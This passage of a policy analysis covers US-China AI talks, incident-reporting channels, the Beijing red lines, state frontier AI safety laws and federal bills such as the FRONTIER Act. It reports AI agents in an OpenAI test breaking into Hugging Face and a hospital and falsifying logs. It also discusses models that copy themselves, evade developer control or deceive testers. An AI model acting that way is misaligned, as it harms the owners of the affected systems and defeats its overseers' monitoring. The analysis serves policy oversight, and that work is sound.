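Another problem is whether to include deliberate attacks that use AI. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes them from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. A government has a clear reason to report an accident, since the other could mistake an unreported accident for an attack, but it has no such reason to report its own spying. If criminals in one country attacked the other, a warning could help both countries, but only if the victim believed the other government was not behind the attack.

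Messages would also have to reach people who understand them. Chinese engineers responding to the hospital break-in would want to know whether the agents were still active, which addresses they were using and how to shut them out. Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. In the United States, CAISI would be a natural choice because its testers know American models, though it would need staff on call. Sisson argues that if an incident affected the systems that control nuclear weapons, communication should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

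Officials have not publicly named the people who would staff the channel or explained what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The agreement is public, but there is no sign yet of an agreed alert threshold or rules for protecting what the two sides tell each other. Officials may have settled some of this privately.

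Confidentiality may be the hardest part to agree on. A useful warning could reveal a software flaw that the agents exploited, and the other government might use the same flaw elsewhere before anyone repaired it. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. They could first share what the victim needs to stop the intrusion, such as the agents' addresses and the affected systems, and share the technical explanation after engineers had repaired the flaw.

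A message through the channel cannot prove that an incident was accidental, because a government that ordered an attack could also call it a mistake. A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed the break-in and includes practical help in ending it, since a real attacker would lose its advantage by sending such a warning. A government can warn that early only if the company reports the incident quickly, so the weakness of domestic reporting rules could undermine the channel.

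### The agenda and the Beijing red lines

The talks come closest to the scientists' red lines on the subject of rogue agents. An incident such as the Hugging Face attack relates directly to the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, and an agent that copied itself onto outside computers would relate to the one on replication. Federal testing in the United States largely leaves out loss of control, so the incident channel may be the first federal commitment to treat loss of control as a practical problem.

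But the channel applies only after an agent has done something, whereas most of the Beijing lines concern what models are able to do. A lab could discover in a closed test that its model can copy itself and evade deletion, and it would have no incident to report. The governments could agree to report dangerous test results as well as break-ins, but companies would object to giving a foreign rival early news of their models' abilities.

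Bessent's concern about non-state actors overlaps with the Beijing line on weapons, since a terrorist group that cannot get a capable model cannot use one to design a pathogen. But the Beijing line rules out AI help with such weapons for anyone, including governments. Under Bessent's protocol, Washington and Beijing could keep the dangerous models while only preventing others from getting them. Both governments would find that easier to accept, and it would still reduce the danger from criminals and terrorists.

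It would also require both governments to reconsider open models, because neither can keep non-state actors from getting a model that anyone can download. Beijing has shown some interest in limits, proposing export controls on Chinese AI tools trained with sensitive data and capable of hacking, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). If those controls covered downloads, they could restrict the spread of hacking models more firmly than anything the United States has asked of its own developers.

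The governments would exchange methods for testing models before release, but each country would decide whether to test and what to do about a bad result. Even this exchange could be difficult for tests of hacking skills, because the American benchmark is classified. CAISI's published simulation would be a better starting point, since China could run something similar without learning American secrets.

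In the Caixin article, Gilad Abiri proposes that the next subject worth discussing is what developers must do before releasing a system. His proposal is closer to what the scientists asked of developers in Beijing. Two governments could require the same safety case and each judge its own companies, so neither would have to accept foreign inspectors. They would still have to decide whether to trust each other's judgements.

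Keeping "human judgment firmly in command", as Bessent put it, is less obviously connected to the list. The Beijing line on replication and improvement allows both with human approval, so a rule about human judgement could cover an AI company's research as well as an army's operations. Bessent's only reported example is military. None of his known proposals deals specifically with power seeking or with models that mislead their testers.

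### Graded levels or a red line

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), argues for graded levels of risk and response instead of an abstract red line. CICIR is a think tank tied to the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence agency, so his proposal may be a better guide to what Chinese officials would accept than a statement by independent scientists, although it is a scholar's argument and not a negotiating position.

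Grading seems to have support elsewhere in China. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, listed common standards for classifying and grading AI risks first among possible subjects for the November talks. It argued that the governments must agree on which situations count as a major risk, and which model behaviours count as serious loss of control, before they can discuss more complicated rules. The commentary, Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, also mentions deadlines for reporting incidents and how to handle failures to report them.

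Severity levels would suit an incident channel well. For example, level one might be an agent that broke the rules inside a closed test, which the company would report domestically. Level two might be an agent that entered an outside computer, which one government would have to warn the other about within a day. Level three might be an agent that reached a hospital or a power grid, which officials from both governments would work together to stop. With only a red line, the governments would have no agreed response to the first two cases, and would have to decide during an emergency whether the third had crossed the line.

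Grading also helps with the undefined words in the Beijing text, such as "substantially" and "unduly". Officials who cannot agree where a ban should begin might still agree that some incidents are worse than others. They could try the lower levels first and revise them based on actual cases.

A defender of red lines would answer that a scale of responses can become a way to manage dangers that nobody should accept. If every level leads only to another report or consultation, a developer never has to stop. Governments could also redefine the levels whenever a valuable model approached the top one. A fixed prohibition is harder to negotiate away, and a response may come too late once a system has escaped human control.

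The two ideas are compatible if the highest level carries a prohibition. The Venice statement combines them by placing early-warning thresholds below the red lines. Liu's approach could define the lower levels, and the scientists' approach could define the point at which development or release must stop. The disagreement would then be about whether the two governments are willing to set that point in advance, and nothing they have announced suggests that they are. A scale without a stopping point would be useful for handling accidents but would not be a red line.

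### Whether the scientists influenced the talks

There is no direct evidence that scientist dialogues such as IDAIS influenced the official talks. The talks cover some of the same subjects as the Beijing statement, but the governments had other reasons to choose them. Mythos made officials worry about hackers in the spring, and the break-ins by AI agents made loss of control a diplomatic problem by the autumn.

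The nearest thing to a clue is a commentary on the talks by Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese state media outlet. To prepare it, the outlet spoke with a core participant in unofficial US-China dialogues, a former OpenAI engineer, and people at organisations that work between the two countries. These conversations don't show that the negotiators consulted such people, or that the participant came from IDAIS.

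The scientists' influence is more plausible on the Chinese side, where senior officials heard the red lines directly from them in 2024. In Washington, the Treasury leads the talks, and it has no known procedure for taking advice from a scientist dialogue. Scientists could still help with the unfinished parts of the incident channel. Chinese and Western researchers could jointly define a reportable loss-of-control incident, with examples of what does and doesn't qualify, and send the definition to both governments. Officials could adopt it without endorsing the five red lines.

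### How much the relationship can bear

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited September results may be close to the most the two governments can achieve together. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still sees some value in talks that help each government understand the risks and build confidence. Chan told AFP that "some kind of arms control treaty for AI" was very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

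Events since September mostly support them. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China threatened countermeasures, and on 4 December its foreign ministry was still complaining of a "technological iron curtain". The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January unless they extend it. Because the AI talks share a mechanism with the trade talks, a breakdown could affect both.

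The military understanding is the main evidence to the contrary. If Bessent described it accurately, the presidents went somewhat further in November than in September, despite the new chip restrictions. But under it, neither president has to restrain a company or slow a laboratory, so it shows little about whether they would accept a limit on frontier models. Zhu Feng, of Nanjing University, told Bloomberg that summit diplomacy was unlikely to change relations substantively.

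Other specialists set a lower standard for the talks. Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University, told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson thought even a modest agreement in November could be a foundation for later cooperation. By that standard, the talks could succeed without a treaty, and a working incident channel would be a considerable achievement.

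The American lead in AI affects how long this opportunity may last. Bessent said there would be no talks if China were ahead, and Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the lead makes it easier for him to approve the talks. But the administration protects that lead partly with chip controls, which give Beijing a reason to distrust Washington. Washington may lose interest in the talks if China closes the gap, but if the controls widen it, Beijing may see any common limit as a way to keep China behind.

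## State laws as a substitute for federal action

An incident channel with China can work only if American companies report serious incidents to some authority, and no general federal rule requires this. California has had such a rule since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will have one from January 2027. All three states also count a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophes they want to prevent.

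States do not need federal permission to regulate AI, because under the Constitution they have a general power to protect their residents' health and safety. A state can demand information from a company, fine it, forbid it to do something dangerous within the state's borders, or ask a court to stop it. California's rules have the widest effect because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are headquartered there. But federal law overrides state law where the two conflict, and the Constitution restricts the agreements a state can make with a foreign government.

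### Which companies and which catastrophes

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety law. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52 to 5 in the Illinois Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and sponsors from both parties.

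SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model has some duties, but the heavier ones fall on "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) provides for penalties only against these large developers. New York and Illinois now use the same thresholds.

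Under all three laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
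- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's definition of catastrophic risk covers more of the Beijing list than any federal measure does. It also sets a figure for financial losses, which the scientists described only as "serious". But the definition depends on probable harm, whereas most of the Beijing lines depend on what a model can do. A model that can copy itself would immediately cross the Beijing line on replication, but in California it would count as a catastrophic risk only if deaths or losses on the required scale were foreseeable.

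The definition excludes information already available elsewhere in much the same form, which partly clarifies what "substantially" means in the Beijing line on weapons. It also excludes lawful federal government activity, so it would not cover a Pentagon project to design weapons with a frontier model.

The revenue threshold spares small companies, but it also reduces the duties of a start-up with a very capable model and few paying customers. A Chinese developer that gives its model away could benefit in the same way.

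### Safety plans and incident reports

Under SB 53, a large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, tests its models against them, responds to the results and uses outside evaluators. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that one gets around the company's oversight. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

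New York and Illinois copied most of this. The table shows the main differences.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
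| Developer must register | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yes, every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Bans a dangerous release | No | No | No |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

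The definition of a "critical safety incident" covers only four kinds of event. The first two are loss of control of a model and theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and these count only if they cause death or bodily injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

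It is debatable whether OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack under this definition. The break-in probably wouldn't qualify if nobody was hurt. The agents also falsified logs, which might qualify because the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not deception. But the company's lawyers could argue that the deception didn't show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. So a state might not receive a report of the kind of incident that the US and Chinese governments want to warn each other about.

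The public will learn little from the incident reports because all three states exempt them from public records laws. California will publish only anonymised, combined information, with its first report due by 1 January 2027. New York's first report will follow in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Scientists could use these published reports to see whether incidents are becoming more common, but probably not to work out what happened in any particular incident.

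### Disclosure with a few prohibitions

None of the three laws bans the release of a dangerous model, but all three ban false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California and Illinois also bar companies from punishing employees responsible for safety who report serious dangers. In New York and Illinois, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a statement that identifies their owners and contacts. This is a weaker version of the model registration the scientists asked for, because the statement gives the state no information about the model itself.

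The closest these laws come to a red line is a limit that a company sets for itself. For example, a developer's framework might say that it won't release a model able to copy itself to outside computers until it can reliably stop the copies. If the developer released such a model without that safeguard, California's attorney general could sue it for breaking its framework. California's law therefore makes a voluntary promise legally binding, which the White House Accord did not do.

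But the company decides what to promise, and it can change the promise as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer in a hurry could remove a red line and then release the model. The $1 million penalty is also small. It is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in just over $500 million, and the largest developers take in far more.

Enforcement also depends on someone noticing a violation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The attorney general has no staff of model testers comparable to CAISI's.

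Scientists could still use these frameworks, because each one must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. If a standards body adopted a threshold for self-replication based on the Beijing line, every large developer would have to explain publicly how it dealt with that threshold. A company could reject the standard, but journalists and legislators could then ask why.

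The opportunities to change the law itself are smaller. The signing announcement by the Governor of California (2025) describes annual recommendations for updating the law in line with new technology and international standards. However, the statute directs the Department of Technology to consider only whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. Academics can contribute to that review, but a proposal to ban a capability would have to go to the legislature. New York's new office has more freedom because it can consider additional reporting and publication requirements. For example, it could ask every developer for the results of a self-replication test, but it could not order a model off the market because of a bad result.

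### New York's ban on unreasonable risk

New York State Senate's original *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have gone further. It forbade large developers to deploy a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damages, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct. It also required developers to put appropriate safeguards in place. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one, and could have asked a court for an injunction that might have kept a model off the market.

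New York later dropped its ban on risky releases. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that Hochul opened negotiations with a proposal that copied California's law almost word for word. Legislators won back only a few stronger measures. She signed the original act on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would replace it. The replacement, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the whole article and omits the ban, the duty to install safeguards and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction. It also cuts maximum penalties to a tenth of the original amounts.

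The replacement also narrowed the law in ways that have attracted less attention. The original covered smaller models trained on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million. It also treated a model acting without a user's request as a reportable incident when the behaviour showed an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, the Hugging Face attack would have been much easier to classify.

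New York's ban on unreasonably risky models may have been in force for eight days. The law firm Alston & Bird gave 19 March 2026 as the original act's starting date, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the replacement on 27 March. There is no sign that anyone used the ban in that time.

Even the original ban was not quite a red line. A court deciding whether a risk was "unreasonable" could compare it with the burden of avoiding it, and perhaps with the model's benefits, which a red line does not allow. Developers could also complain, with some justification, that they would learn what the word meant only after they had released a model and the state had sued. A list of forbidden capabilities with agreed tests would be clearer, but New York had neither.

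California's legislature passed a comparable ban in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed the bill and signed the milder SB 53 a year later. The legislatures of two large states have now voted to limit the release of dangerous models, and in each case the governor kept the limit from lasting. To succeed, another attempt would need a governor willing to keep the ban or enough votes to override a veto.

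States can also sue under their general laws. In June 2026 Florida, a Republican state, became the first state to file a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman. It accused them of knowingly releasing an unsafe product that facilitates self-harm and violence. In September its attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. No ruling on the request is known. If the court agreed, its order would restrict development as well as release, which none of the three frontier laws does. But the case depends on harm that Florida says has already happened, while a red line is meant to prevent the first disaster.

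### Auditors in Illinois and California

From 2028, Illinois will require each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complies with the state law's framework and disclosure requirements. Neither California nor New York requires such audits. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

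The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets audit rules that cover much of what the White House Accord leaves to the companies. It bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor must see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

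The auditor must judge whether the company "substantially complied" with the requirements, not whether its models are safe. A developer with a weak framework could pass every audit by following it. But if the framework contained a red line, an outsider would check each year whether the company had respected it, and California has no equivalent check.

California is creating a profession of AI auditors without making audits compulsory. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a voluntary system of state-approved "independent verification organizations". According to a California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysis, these organizations can judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. AB 1405 will require auditors to register from 2029. A developer that chooses an audit may reduce its legal liability if its AI causes harm, according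 to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

Nine days later Newsom ordered officials to speed up some of these deadlines and convened experts to recommend stronger safety laws. His order raises the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies and of a government-verified "kill switch". Scientists who want a state to adopt a red line could start with this group, since it is already considering ways to stop a model, though it can only make recommendations.

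### Trump's attempt to override the states

The federal government can normally override state law, which is called preemption, only through an act of Congress, a treaty or a regulation that Congress has authorised. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. Trump then tried to restrain the states through the executive branch.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365. He wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard" for AI in place of 50 conflicting ones. He told the attorney general to form an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any money from a federal broadband programme that was left after they had paid to build networks.

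The order doesn't cancel any state law. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws or ban state AI regulation. He is right about the order itself, and the administration seems to have accepted this in practice by planning lawsuits, each of which a judge would decide. But a state that wanted to keep its broadband money might weaken its law without waiting for a ruling.

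The order suggests arguing in court that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs even though most of the affected farms were in other states. New York has also limited its law to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state.

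Free speech challenges may be a greater threat to the three frontier laws. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report on how they moderate content. A developer could argue that a state is forcing it to publish opinions about risk. The states could answer that test results and incident reports are facts about a dangerous product. A direct ban on a capability would be less vulnerable to this argument because it wouldn't require developers to say anything.

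The Federal Trade Commission joined the effort on 1 July 2026, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, federal regulation would override a state measure such as Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict, even if Congress has not said so explicitly. Under the theory in Trump's order, a state that makes a developer alter a model's truthful outputs is forcing it to deceive consumers, which federal law prohibits. EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. Even if the theory succeeded, it would have little effect on SB 53 or its successors, because a company can report an escaped agent without changing its model's outputs.

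Colorado is the main test so far, though its 2024 act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, not with catastrophes. xAI and the Justice Department sued over it. Before any court ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it removed many of the safety and testing requirements. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it was still unclear on 29 November whether the task force or the commission's theory would produce a court ruling before Congress passed a law. No court is known to have struck down or upheld any of the three frontier laws.

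The Colorado case shows that a lawsuit can influence a state law without a judgment, but the size of its effect is unclear because legislators had already postponed the act in 2025, before Trump's order, and might have rewritten it anyway. Elsewhere the pressure had little visible effect. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order, and her later concessions followed California's text. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that by June 2026 states were "increasingly" regulating AI despite Trump's warning. Illinois passed the strictest audit rule of the three.

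Trump's complaint about conflicting state rules is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a core template, though Levi and colleagues still see a growing patchwork. A developer can use mostly the same framework in all three states but must track different deadlines.

The states have also prepared for a federal rule. Officials in California and New York may accept equivalent federal incident reports in place of state ones, while Illinois also requires an equivalent federal audit requirement. California's law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the Pentagon or the NSA could exempt some of a developer's work by including secrecy terms in one.

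On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force that will incorporate the work of the earlier litigation group and coordinate the department's civil suits on AI. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* says the task force's effect is not yet clear. Its priorities also include fraud and foreign misuse of AI, so suits against states may become a smaller part of the work. It is also possible that more lawyers will work on those suits.

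Opposition to preemption comes from both parties. In late September, 26 attorneys general asked Congress for protection of state authority over AI, mandatory safety testing, and international coordination to prevent "uncontrollable superintelligence", according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). They asked Congress because states have little power to arrange such coordination themselves.

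### Dealing with foreign governments

The Constitution bars states from making treaties. Its Compact Clause also requires a state to get Congress's consent for any "Agreement or Compact" with another state or a foreign power. Read literally, the clause would cover almost any deal between California and a foreign government.

Courts have read the Compact Clause less strictly. In *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a case about a state border, the Supreme Court indicated that states need Congress's consent only for agreements that increase their political power in a way that could interfere with federal supremacy. Later judges have looked for signs such as a joint body with real authority, or a promise that neither side may change its law alone. It is less certain how far this approach applies to agreements with foreign governments.

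Courts can also strike down a state law that interferes with foreign policy, even if the state has signed no agreement. Massachusetts once refused to buy from most companies that did business with Burma because of the military government's human rights record. Congress then passed its own sanctions and let the president adjust them. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state law because it undermined the president's ability to use economic pressure in negotiations.

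A comparable AI case might be a California law barring state agencies from buying any model developed in a country that had not adopted the Beijing red lines. If Congress had given the president authority to negotiate with China over AI and to decide which restrictions to impose, a court could find that the law interfered with that authority. A rule applying the same safety test to every model would be legally safer, since its purpose would be to protect Californians and not to change another country's policy.

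*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) is more worrying for the present laws because it concerned disclosure. California had required insurers to publish details of policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. The federal government's agreements with Germany and other countries favoured voluntary settlements. The Court held, five to four, that California's law conflicted with the president's foreign policy, even though no federal statute or agreement expressly displaced it.

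Suppose Trump and Xi signed a formal agreement under which companies reported AI incidents only to the two national governments, to protect both countries' secrets. A developer might argue, citing *Garamendi*, that California's reporting rule conflicted with the agreement. California would answer that it was protecting its residents from an accident and keeping the reports confidential. It could add that in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Court described its earlier rulings on such agreements as covering a narrow set of circumstances, the settlement of civil claims. California would have a good chance of winning, though its chances would be worse if the agreement explicitly mentioned state reporting. Trump's general remarks against "globalist regulation" would be much weaker grounds for a challenge.

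California's carbon market shows what a state can still do. California and Quebec each limit greenhouse gas emissions and require companies to hold permits for what they emit. In 2014 they linked their markets so that companies in either place could use permits from the other. In 2019 the first Trump administration sued, arguing that the agreement was an unconstitutional treaty or compact and that it interfered with foreign policy.

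A federal district court in California rejected these arguments in two rulings in 2020. The judge found the agreement was not a treaty and lacked the usual marks of a compact, since each government kept its own law and could change it or leave. In the second ruling, he found the administration had not shown that the market interfered with its conduct of foreign affairs. The Justice Department appealed but dropped the case in 2021, after Biden took office, so the rulings are encouraging for states but don't bind other courts.

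An AI agreement could follow the same pattern. California and a foreign government could each adopt the same definition of a self-replicating model and the same test, write the rule into their own laws, and exchange advice on how to apply it. Each would police its own companies and remain free to withdraw. A joint inspectorate with power over developers in both places, or a promise by California never to weaken its rule without the other government's consent, would be much harder to defend.

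Sharing incident reports with foreign governments would require some legal changes. SB 53 allows California to send reports to the federal government and to its own officials, but neither it nor the Illinois law lists foreign governments as recipients. New York's office can send them to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones, though nobody has tested that reading. Even a lawful exchange with China would attract more opposition than one with Quebec, because the reports could describe software flaws that a rival might exploit.

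States can deal more freely with scientists than with foreign governments. A dialogue such as IDAIS is not a foreign power, so California officials can receive its red lines, discuss them with Chinese and Western researchers, and propose one as state law without asking Congress. If China then adopted the same limit on its own, the two rules would match without a signed agreement between California and Beijing.

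## Congress after the 2026 elections

Unlike California, Congress can set a red line for the whole country, pay for federal testers and, through the Senate, approve a treaty. Democrats won both houses on 3 November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027, with Trump still president. They will have 260 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority since 1990, and two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Jake Johnson wins Minnesota US House district following recount* (2026). In the Senate they will have 56 of 100 seats, counting the independents who vote with them.

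### Powers over an unwilling president

Congress's strongest tool is a statute, which could ban a capability, name the test for it and set the penalty. The president would have to sign the bill, or Congress would have to override his veto, and his officials would then have to enforce it. If Congress doubts they will, it can also let state attorneys general or injured people sue.

Congress also controls federal spending. It could raise the budget of CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, on condition that the centre tests models for self-replication and publishes the results. It could also bar the Justice Department from spending money on lawsuits against California's SB 53, just as it has barred the department since 2014 from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. The president can veto a spending bill, but a veto may shut down part of the government, so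 he has a reason to accept conditions he dislikes.

The annual defence bill is useful for much the same reason. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, and members attach other proposals to it because they expect it to become law. Trump vetoed the bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him. It was the only veto Congress overrode in his first term.

The AI provisions most likely to get into the next defence bill concern chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push by both parties to add export restrictions, including a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. These restrictions would slow Chinese developers without limiting what American ones may build, and could make it harder to negotiate a shared red line with China.

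Under the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, the State Department must send Congress the text of international agreements and write down any that were only spoken. Since 2023 the law has also covered some non-binding understandings, including those that a leader of the House or Senate foreign affairs committee asks about in writing. A committee chair could use it to ask what Trump and Xi agreed about military AI in Shenzhen. The main evidence of what they agreed is Bessent's account, and the department might reply that the two leaders' conversation was not an agreement.

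A treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, but the president decides whether to negotiate it, whether to submit it to the Senate and whether to ratify it afterwards. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) the Supreme Court said Congress was "powerless to invade" the field of negotiation. Congress can call for the United States to seek an agreement on red lines, but it cannot make Trump send negotiators or offer China anything.

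Congress could partly get around this with a conditional law, such as a ban on self-replicating models that takes effect once China has an equivalent ban. Such a law would address the argument that American limits only help China, and it would not require talks. Someone would still have to decide whether the Chinese rule was equivalent and whether Chinese companies obeyed it.

### The 99 to 1 vote and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

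On 1 July 2025 the Senate, then under Republican control, voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Almost no senator would vote to cancel state rules when Congress had nothing to replace them with. But the vote left the law unchanged, so it doesn't show that 99 senators wanted limits on AI. Some may have objected to the moratorium's length or its inclusion in a budget bill.

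That September, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill to create an AI testing programme at the Energy Department. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could "reach artificial superintelligence, exceed human oversight or operational control" or threaten humanity's existence. Officials would also prepare options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization". The energy secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent framework.

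The bill directly addresses loss of control, which CAISI's 2025 mandate leaves out. The bill's programme would produce evidence for setting a red line, but the decision to set one would come later.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill on frontier models is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. In June they had published a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have restricted state laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

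The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as the state laws do, but its company thresholds are more likely to cover a start-up with a powerful model and few customers. It counts a developer as "large" if over three years the developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The state thresholds for companies depend on revenue alone.

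The bill would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they follow it. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Unlike the state laws, the bill would count loss of control as an incident even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

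The biggest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a government-licensed verifier. The verifier would have access to the company's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would judge at least every six months whether the company's precautions are good enough. This is closer to the independent review of safety cases that the scientists proposed in Venice than Illinois's audits are, since those will check only whether a company complies with the law.

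But the verifier's standard is almost the opposite of a red line. Precautions are "acceptable" if a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh "its level of catastrophic risk". A verifier could approve a model able to copy itself without permission if the model was also expected to lead to new medicines and the company's safeguards looked strong. The Beijing line would forbid that model regardless of its benefits.

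Section 8 is closer to what the scientists asked for. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", without having to weigh the benefits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewal only after a new finding. A company that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful violations would be crimes.

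No federal office has had a general power like this over frontier models. But the secretary "may" use it and would not have to, and while Trump is president the secretary will be someone he chose. A verifier who found an imminent risk would have to refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but could not stop the model. Section 8 would also be the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on these grounds, so if the secretary refused to act, no other agency could.

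Enforcement of the audit and verification rules would depend less on the administration, because state attorneys general who opted in could sue for up to $1 million per violation per day. However, if the federal attorney general sued a company for violating the verification rules, a state's case about the same violation would have to wait. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a company could bring a weak case and settle it cheaply.

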